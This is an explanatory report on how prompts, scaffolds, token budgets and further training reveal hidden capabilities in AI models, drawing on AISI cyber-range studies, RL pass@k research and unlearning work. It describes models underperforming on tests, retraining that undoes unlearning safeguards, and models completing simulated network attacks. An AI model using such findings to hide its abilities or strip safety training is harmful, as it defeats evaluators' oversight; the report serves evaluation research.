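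Published results often don't isolate such effects, because testers change several things at once. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for tasks that the model can complete half of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR used one scaffold for most models but modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. METR (2026) later switched evaluation software and expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in the same update. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, but we can't tell from this how much the software contributed.

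### Chess in a text-completion model

In all these cases, the testers at least knew which ability they were looking for. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for writing English text. Within days, people online discovered that it could play chess about as well as a skilled human player.

*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) explains how to elicit a language model's ability to play chess. Carlini gave the model a record of the game so far in standard chess notation, under a heading that named two famous grandmasters, and asked it to continue the text. It played at least a few thousand moves, none of them illegal. GPT-4, supposedly the better model, could not finish a game against him without making several illegal moves.

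Estimates of the models' chess ability quickly went out of date. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* originally put ChatGPT's rating at around 1000. A correction later added to the post put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1800–2000 with the right prompt. The prompt cannot explain the whole difference, because these are different models.

Carlini did hold the model fixed in an experiment with chess puzzles. He presented each position with either the real game that led to it or a legal but absurd series of moves that reached the same position. The model did half as well after the absurd moves. It may have inferred that the players were weak and continued in the same style, or it may have lost track of the board. The first explanation would make this a natural example of a model underperforming because it imitates people, which is one of the causes on Redwood Research's list.

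OpenAI's chat models could also play chess better than they first appeared to. Willison (2024) describes experiments that the blogger Dynomight published more than a year after the original discovery. Giving the models three examples of positions with good replies greatly improved their play, and making them repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one also helped.

Someone who knew what was in the training data might have thought to look for this ability. Willison cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. This does not establish what GPT-3.5 was trained on, but it suggests using the contents of the training data to choose which abilities to test. Outsiders usually cannot do this, because developers disclose little about their data.

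### How predictable the gains are

The Naptime results allow a simple check on how well gains carry over. On buffer overflows, the scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score by 0.69. A forecaster who expected the same gain elsewhere would have made these predictions:

| Model and test | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, buffer overflow | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, buffer overflow | 0.69 | 0.01 |
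| GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption | 0.95 | 0.32 |

All three are far too high, even though the scaffold was the same and both groups of tests concerned memory flaws. The direction was easier to predict, since the score rose in each case. But the single-attempt results on memory corruption show that even the direction was not reliable for every model.

Across model generations, the gain from a given technique seems to rise and then fall. A weak model cannot use the prompt or scaffold, a stronger one benefits greatly, and a later one either does the same thing by default or already scores close to the maximum. Chain-of-thought prompting went through all these stages. Scaffolding on RE-Bench may now be at the last one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on a pass-or-fail version of the tasks, which leaves almost no room for a better scaffold to raise the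 score. Forecasters can use this pattern only if they know which stage the next model has reached, and the only sure way to find out is to test it.

The AI Security Institute describes current elicitation methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks", which fits these results. A tester can better predict whether a score will rise by looking for something specific that a real user would have but the test lacks. Meta's models could not run the program they were attacking, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had not been told what to do. Either problem is a good reason to expect a higher score once someone fixes it, but the tester can't predict from it how much higher the score will be.

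### Why known cases cannot give a rate

People who find a hidden ability usually write about it. People who spend a week trying new prompts and get no improvement mostly do not. To estimate how often a low score conceals a much higher one, a forecaster would need to know:

rate = searches that found a large gain / all searches of similar thoroughness

Published cases are only some of the successful searches, and nobody knows whether people have made closer to 20 serious searches or 2,000. Ten known successes would mean a success rate of one in two if they made 20, but one in 200 if they made 2,000.

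The choice of what to re-test adds to the problem. Glazunov and Brand saw that models in Meta's test lacked things that human security researchers rely on, so they had reason to expect an unusually large gain. Their result is weak evidence about the gain to expect on a test that already provides good tools. The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because even a complete record of searches would leave out the abilities that every search missed.

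The AI Security Institute has its researchers share negative results from elicitation experiments with one another, mainly to avoid repeating work. If testers published such records, forecasters could calculate how often attempts at elicitation raise scores on the models and tasks those testers chose. Forecasters would learn more if testers picked existing evaluations at random, fixed the amount of effort in advance, and reported every attempt to raise the scores.

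## Changing the inference budget

A token budget is easier to study than a prompt or a scaffold because it is a number. A tester can give a model one million tokens, then ten million, and plot the scores. If the scores are still rising at the largest budget, the curve suggests what a user who spends more might get. Scores can level off for reasons that have little to do with the model, so a flat curve doesn't establish that spending more won't help.

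*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 2026) tested six models with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, often at least ten times what published tests allow. The models were three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations, graded against doctors' criteria) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects).

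A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it can use a budget of millions of tokens only if the scaffold shortens the earlier text. When the text in front of the model passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary that the model had written. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback and five without, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. With feedback, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the attempt ended once it was. Without feedback, it learned only that its answer had been saved. An attempt also ended if another language model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

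McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a string hidden in a target system. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The attempts ran to 50 and 100 million tokens, and the model always learned whether it had succeeded.

### Success curves and growth at the cap

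The cumulative success curve gives the share of attempts that have produced a correct answer by the time they have used t tokens:

S(t) = attempts with a correct answer within t tokens / all attempts

On tests with partial credit, S(t) is the average of the best scores so far. The curve never falls, because an attempt that has succeeded stays counted even if the model later changes its answer. It therefore doesn't show when a model replaces a good answer with a worse one, which sometimes happened on HealthBench.

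To check whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast it rises over the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from a doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2, about 0.30, gives the gain per tenfold increase. Suppose a model has solved 40% of tasks at 5 million tokens and 43% at the cap of 10 million. Its growth is 3 / 0.30, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as level when growth is below 1 point, so this one is still rising steeply even though the last doubling added only 3 points.

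The 1-point threshold is strict enough for luck to matter. With five attempts at each of 100 tasks, two late successes put a curve above the threshold. One late success is enough on FrontierMath, where McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 tasks.

The whole curve comes from the same long attempts, rather than from separate attempts at each budget. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026) warns that the two methods can give different results. A person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's, and a model that is told its budget may do the same. Its score one million tokens into a long attempt may therefore be lower than its score when it is given only a million tokens and told so. METR does not know how large this effect is.

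### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares the score at the largest budget in published tests with the score at McFadyen and colleagues' cap, averaged over models and both feedback conditions. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
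| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two large gains varied widely across models, with spreads of 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, so the averages are a poor forecast for any one model. FrontierMath also had 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half tasks.

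The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the cap was just 37% above the usual budget. Scores there rose almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as they did on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget.

The measured gain also depends on which budget is treated as "usual". Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro stop a model after 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to about 0.5 to 16 million tokens. They measured the gain from the top of this range, and a tester who stopped at the bottom would miss much more of the model's capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%.

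Readers of a published score often cannot tell which part of the curve it comes from. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on these tests, including developers' announcements and public leaderboards. Forty-two did not give a token budget.

### Feedback and the user without a checker

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five tests, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether each answer was correct made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Models solved about 24% of those questions with their first answer, and eventually solved about 50% with feedback and 33% without it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where further answers added 16.0 points with feedback and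 12.7 without it. It made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three tests.

A programmer may get feedback from automatic tests, and a mathematician may get it from a proof checker. Someone asking for expert advice usually has neither, so a score obtained with feedback overstates how well the model would perform for that person.

Even the 33% is too high for users, because an attempt in either condition counts as a success if any of its answers was correct, and a user who receives twelve different answers doesn't know which one to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it. A small pilot suggests that another language model could recover much of the loss on some tests by choosing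 among the answers. A forecast about a model's users should therefore state how they will choose an answer, as well as how many tokens they can afford.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A user can put five million tokens into one long attempt or ten attempts of half a million each. Splitting the budget this way raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions that models solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the share only from 63% to 65%, and ten attempts did better than one only when the total was close to the 10-million-token cap. A short attempt at a hard mathematics problem may run out of tokens before the model makes progress.

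The largest gain from splitting was on HealthBench, from 50% to 78%, but some of it is probably noise. For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues counted a conversation as solved if it scored above 0.38 out of a maximum of 1. The language model that graded the answers often disagreed with two stronger graders, and the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because the scores were too low as often as they were too high. The errors do cancel in an average, but ten attempts give a conversation ten chances to pass because of a generous grade. This is much less of a problem on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

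Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the newest solved fewer tasks with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who divides the budget in the way that worked best for last year's model could therefore underestimate this year's model.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Suppose that an older model solves 30% of a set of tasks and its successor solves 50% on the same budget. The successor may solve harder tasks, succeed more often on the same tasks, or need fewer tokens. The explanation affects what a forecaster can infer from the older model. If the successor only needs fewer tokens, its curve of score against budget is the older model's curve shifted to the left, and the older model could catch up by using more tokens. METR thinks there is some reason to believe that new models instead reach scores that would have been almost impossible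 for earlier models on any budget.

McFadyen and colleagues separated the three effects by looking at individual tasks. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model solves tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on tasks of average difficulty.

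| Test | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Reach improved on every test, and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on only four tests, and on those the newer models also solved tasks that the older ones did not. A forecaster who started from an older model's curve and assumed only that its successor would need fewer tokens would therefore usually have underestimated scores at large budgets. On three of the tests, including the capture-the-flag challenges, reach improved mainly on the harder tasks.

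These averages are less useful for predicting success on a particular task. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Cyber ranges

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that the success rate on capture-the-flag challenges rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. Researchers call this relationship log-linear because it forms a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Many attackers could afford that, but a tester has to pay for repeated attempts at every task.

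Longer tests gave a similar curve. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covered seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. On one of the ranges, The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an average of 16 for attempts of up to 100 million. AISI points out that the person running the model needs no particular technical skill to get this gain. They only need enough money to buy more tokens, whereas a better scaffold has to be built.

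In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, and AISI found that its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished the range in six of ten attempts. That version also finished the second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model AISI had tested by mid-2026 could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for the version that finished six of ten attempts.

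### Tokens and the length of a task

The tasks that need the most tokens tend to be those that take people the longest. AISI compared the cheapest successful attempt at each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person 20 times as long therefore needs 8 to 20 times as many tokens. If a one-hour task takes a model 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task should take 16 to 40 million. That estimate fits The Last Ones, which AISI now estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, but individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. The human times are also uncertain. AISI previously estimated 14 hours for The Last Ones.

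A fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first, which lowers estimates of a model's time horizon. AISI measures the horizon at an 80% success rate and normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task. For the most capable models, raising the budget to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours of human work to about 14 hours.

The 14-hour estimate is rough because it exceeds the longest task in the test, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier kept the smaller budget partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon.

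The budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving. For models released in the year to mid-2026, the horizon grew about 60% faster on a logarithmic scale with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's February 2026 estimate for the smaller budget, would grow about sixfold in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold. A forecaster who applied the slower trend to users with large budgets would soon badly underestimate the horizon.

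### Where more spending did not help

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, found a case in which a larger budget made almost no difference. Models had to search security logs to answer 31 questions about recorded attacks on a fictional company. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. On a set of attack challenges, the same model scored 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with $2.10. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defence depends more on searching well than on spending more. The extra money often paid for further searches after the model had missed the important evidence.

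The test of the higher limit is weaker than it looks, because the runs didn't cost more. The full set cost about $39 with the higher limit and $44 with the lower one. A separate limit of 250 messages cut off 14 of the 93 attempts with the higher limit. The questions were also old and public, and three other models scored at least half of the points without access to the logs, probably in part from memory. A larger budget would not improve memorized answers.

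Other models in the study did not split simply between attack and defence. Kassianik and colleagues compared each model's full score with the score it would have had if stopped at $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points on the attack challenges and 2.6 on the defensive questions, but GPT-5.5 gained 2.6 on attack and 6.9 on defence. Each model's smaller gain came where it had already scored above 90% at the lower limit and had little room to improve. DeepSeek v4 Flash is better evidence for a real difference between attack and defence, since it gained nothing on defence despite starting at 73%.

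*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reviewed a wider range of published results and found diminishing returns in models from every period. This is compatible with the cyber results, because on a log-linear curve, going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds as much as going from 1 to 2 million. Each extra token adds less, even though the curve never levels off. But the paper also found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, unlike in AISI's results.

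Part of the difference may come from the method. Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best scores within each range of token use, so different models make up different parts of the curve. If the models that used the most tokens were weaker, the curve would flatten or fall even if each of them improved with a larger budget. Most of the tests were also sets of questions, which give a model fewer chances to try things and correct mistakes than a simulated network does. Even in these data, the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, so a plateau in one generation of models is a poor guide to where the next will stop improving.

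### What a curve can predict

If a curve is still rising at the cap, a larger budget will probably raise the score, but the size of the increase is harder to predict. In the earlier example, the model went from 40% to 43% over the last doubling, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale would reach about 53% at 100 million tokens. If the true gain over that doubling was 2 points, the forecast would be 50%, and if it was 4 points, 56%. The curve must also flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. AISI lists whether runs with small budgets can predict performance at large budgets as an open question, and is developing methods to make such predictions.

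A flat curve needs to be explained before it can support a forecast. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a curve can be flat because the tasks are too easy or too hard. Both happened on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond it, while the later version of Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of them. Similar flat curves would therefore lead to different forecasts for the two models' successors.

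The test itself can also stop a curve from rising. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 31% of McFadyen and colleagues' attempts ended because the model repeated itself, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. Raising the token cap could have helped very few of them, though a scaffold that pushed the model towards new approaches might have used the extra tokens better. In Kassianik and colleagues' study, DeepSeek v4 Pro gained nothing on the attack challenges above $0.80, but its spending limit there was $0.75. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at those challenges, so its score would have been zero with any budget.

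A tester can check for these problems by looking at why the failed attempts ended. If most of them ran out of tokens, the score is likely to rise with the budget. If they stopped for another reason, the tester should change the stopping rule or the scaffold before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

Even a well-founded plateau applies only to the model tested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that these two models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A curve of GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate would be flat at zero, so it would provide no slope for predicting its successors' results.

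The budget a forecaster should assume also changes as prices fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of AI performance falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimates vary widely. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost about $14 in a year. A developer who judges an ability safe to release because few people can afford to elicit it may have to revisit that decision within months.

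## Further training of ordinary models

Changing a model's prompt, scaffold or token budget leaves its weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights or access to a fine-tuning service can also train the model further, which can raise its scores much more. A forecaster needs to know whether tests of the original model help predict what training will add. To find out, researchers compare models before and after training, or compare a model that once had an ability with one that never did.

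### Pass@k before and after reinforcement learning

RL with an automatic check on the final answer has raised models' scores in mathematics and programming so much that many people believed it taught them new ways to reason. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the original models could already find the same solutions if they had more attempts. They used pass@k to compare base models, which had only been pre-trained, with RL-trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems. Most of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

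With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better than their base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test. On Minerva, one of the six sets, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. Another RL-trained model was nearly 30% ahead of its base model with one attempt but still ended up behind. The pattern was the same for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures.

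A hypothetical set of 100 problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves 20 of the problems on 90% of its attempts, solves 60 on 2% of its attempts, and never solves the last 20. RL raises 40 of the 60 rarely solved problems to 90%, but the model stops solving the other 20 altogether. The average scores are then:

pass@k before RL = 0.2 × (1 − 0.1^k) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.98^k)

pass@k after RL = 0.6 × (1 − 0.1^k)

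| Attempts per problem (k) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| 55 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| 128 | 75.5% | 60.0% |

Training has nearly tripled the single-attempt score without making any new problem solvable. Some solutions have become far more common, and the model has lost others. Yue and colleagues think RL did much the same to the models they tested, which would mean it elicited existing capabilities rather than teaching new ones.

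They have other evidence for this view. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the base model could solve almost every problem that the RL-trained model solved. The base model also assigned a high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. In another experiment, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while pass@256 fell.

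Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model at every k. The stronger model seems to have taught the smaller one ways of reasoning that it did not produce on its own.

Pass@k can show that a solution has become rare, but not that it has vanished. If RL cut the success rate on a problem from 2% to 0.1%, the model would still fail all 128 attempts about 88% of the time, and the problem would look unsolvable. Likewise, a base model that fails 1,024 times in a row could have a success rate as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of such a run.

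### Whether the base models were guessing

A model can reach a correct final answer in mathematics by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, RL improved correct reasoning at every value of k. This suggests that the base models' lead at large k comes from counting solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

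Yue and colleagues had anticipated this issue and read some of the solutions themselves. They looked at problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts, where lucky answers should matter most. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, and the RL-trained model for four of six.

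Most of these rare successes were therefore genuine, but the counts do not show which model can solve more problems, because each list contains only the problems that one model rarely solves. If RL raised a problem's solve rate from 2% to 90%, that problem would not be on the RL-trained model's list.

The programming results are a better reply. It is almost impossible to write a program that passes every test by guessing, and the models without the extra RL still overtook the RL-trained ones at large k. Guessing may explain part of the effect in mathematics, but it can't explain this. (The starting models in these tests had already had some fine-tuning, so they were not pure base models.)

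### Longer training and problems the base model never solves

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that RL might add abilities if it ran for longer or on less familiar tasks. They leave open whether a much larger run would overtake the base model. When they raised the number of answers the model tried per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better. This change let the model explore more but didn't test prolonged training. Pass@256 fell as training went on, which suggests that more of the same training might not help.

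*The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly concluded that, on mathematical and other reasoning tasks, RL as then practised mostly preserved the range of problems a base model could solve. It also reports the opposing view that this pattern appears only in specialised subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that RL can greatly expand a model's reasoning in others. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) takes a middle position, in which training has two stages and the range of solvable problems can both shrink and expand. If so, two researchers who stopped the same run at different points could reach different conclusions about what RL does.

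The disagreement matters most for problems that the base model almost never solves, because ordinary RL has almost no successes to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which sets the order of the training problems, can overcome this limit. By the paper's test, RL has expanded the range of problems the model can solve if the trained model solves some that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts. If only the single-attempt score rises, RL has mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

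*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains how RL could pass this test by training the model on parts of a problem it can already solve. The effect could be large. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the base model has an independent 40% chance of getting each one right. It completes the whole task on about one in 10,000 attempts (0.4^10), so 128 attempts give it a 1.3% chance of at least one success. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task on 35% of its attempts (0.9^10).

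Elicitation and teaching are hard to tell apart in this case, because the model could already do every step but could hardly ever put them together. A forecaster would have expected almost nothing from RL based on pass@128 for the whole task, but might have foreseen the jump by testing each step separately. Real tasks rarely divide into ten independent steps, but testing the parts of a task is still a sensible check when a model always fails the whole.

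*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines the content of solutions instead of counting them. It compares the competing explanations by intervening on the base model of one RL-trained model while the base model works on hard competition problems. It concludes that RL contributes a few decisions that the base model would not make. If so, both sides are partly right, because a base model could write nearly all of a good solution but would make the wrong decision at a few points. The paper covers only one RL-trained model, so it is too early to say how general this is.

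A base model's occasional successes are a good reason to expect RL to raise its single-attempt score, but its pass@k doesn't reliably predict how high that score will go. Yue and colleagues tested six RL algorithms and found that, on test problems like those in training, the base model's pass@256 was 42.6 to 43.9 points higher than the trained models' single-attempt scores. With a curriculum or a stronger teacher, training could instead raise the single-attempt score above the base model's pass@k.

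### Relearning a skill after its removal

Developers also train models to stop showing some ability, and forecasters must then predict how much retraining would bring it back. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) began by studying this in small artificial models, where they could see what fine-tuning had changed. They trained models to count certain letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only one of those letters, in some cases until the models no longer counted the others correctly.

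The original skill often survived fine-tuning. When fine-tuning had used small updates, removing as few as 5 to 15 neurons improved the model's performance on the original count. Jain and colleagues call the change a wrapper, meaning a small adjustment on top of the old skill that leaves it mostly intact. Retraining restored perfect or nearly perfect counting within 100 to 1,000 steps in the most favourable cases and about 3,000 in the least favourable. A control model that had first learned to count a different letter needed about 4,500 steps.

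They then used small language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned six of them in different ways not to write stories with a plot twist, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps, between 44% and 88% of the six models' stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen a twist in pre-training. This comparison flatters the result, because four of the six were still writing twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before the retraining began. Only two had come down to the control's starting level of 12%:

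| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model with twists removed | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Second model with twists removed | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Model that never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models still relearned faster, but by less than the headline range suggests. The samples also seem small. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from about 16 stories, and the difference between 44% and 31% would then be two stories. The loss is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control models never reached.

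By 3,000 steps, the control wrote as many twists as the others. Knowing whether a model once had a skill therefore helps a great deal in predicting the result of brief retraining, but much less as the retraining gets longer. Twists are easy to learn, though, and a model that had never seen any chemistry would presumably take far longer to catch up.

### Unlearning compared with data filtering

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model that has already learned it. They mostly work by further training, so they may only add a wrapper that hides the knowledge. Data filtering instead removes the relevant documents before pre-training, so the model never learns the material and there is nothing to uncover later, as with Jain and colleagues' control model.

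In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering pre-training data to keep models from gaining knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A list of key terms flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The simpler filter, which used only the key terms, removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests.

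O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biology questions from WMDP, which are not dangerous in themselves. A model can get 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right just by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version that scores each answer separately, so that the model cannot compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

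They then retrained the models on scientific text about the missing subject. Other researchers had usually undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. The filtered models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Even training on unrelated text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but did not change the filtered models' scores. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still put the limit of the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods at several hundred steps.

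The larger figure, 300 million tokens, is only about 1/1,800 of the text these models were pre-trained on, and each retraining run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded group could do by training a hundred times as long. It also depends on the attackers' data, and someone with better data than the researchers used might need fewer steps.

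Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. As with the French–English dictionary, it is doubtful that the ability was latent, since the passage supplied the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model. Circuit breaking complemented filtering by making it harder for models to use the passage. However, no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the passage.

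Scores can also mislead in the other direction, since a small rise after retraining may have little to do with the return of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models false information about biological threats, expecting this to lower their scores further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores instead. They suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

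### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Facts about a particular subject are relatively easy to filter out because they come from a fairly small set of documents. Hacking ability is harder to filter out because it draws on general programming skill, which developers want to keep. The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this difficulty with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

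*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training increased. The company traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pre-training and post-training) and in the RL tasks. It removed that material from both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. It also trained a version with the material left in, which allowed a direct comparison.

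Moonshot's own test asks the model to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the version without the removal of hacking skills scored 90.5%, the released model 81%, the earlier K3 33.3%, and V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from DeepSeek, 85.7%.

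The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks solved out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test may have only 21 tasks. If so, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, and the true effect could be larger or smaller.

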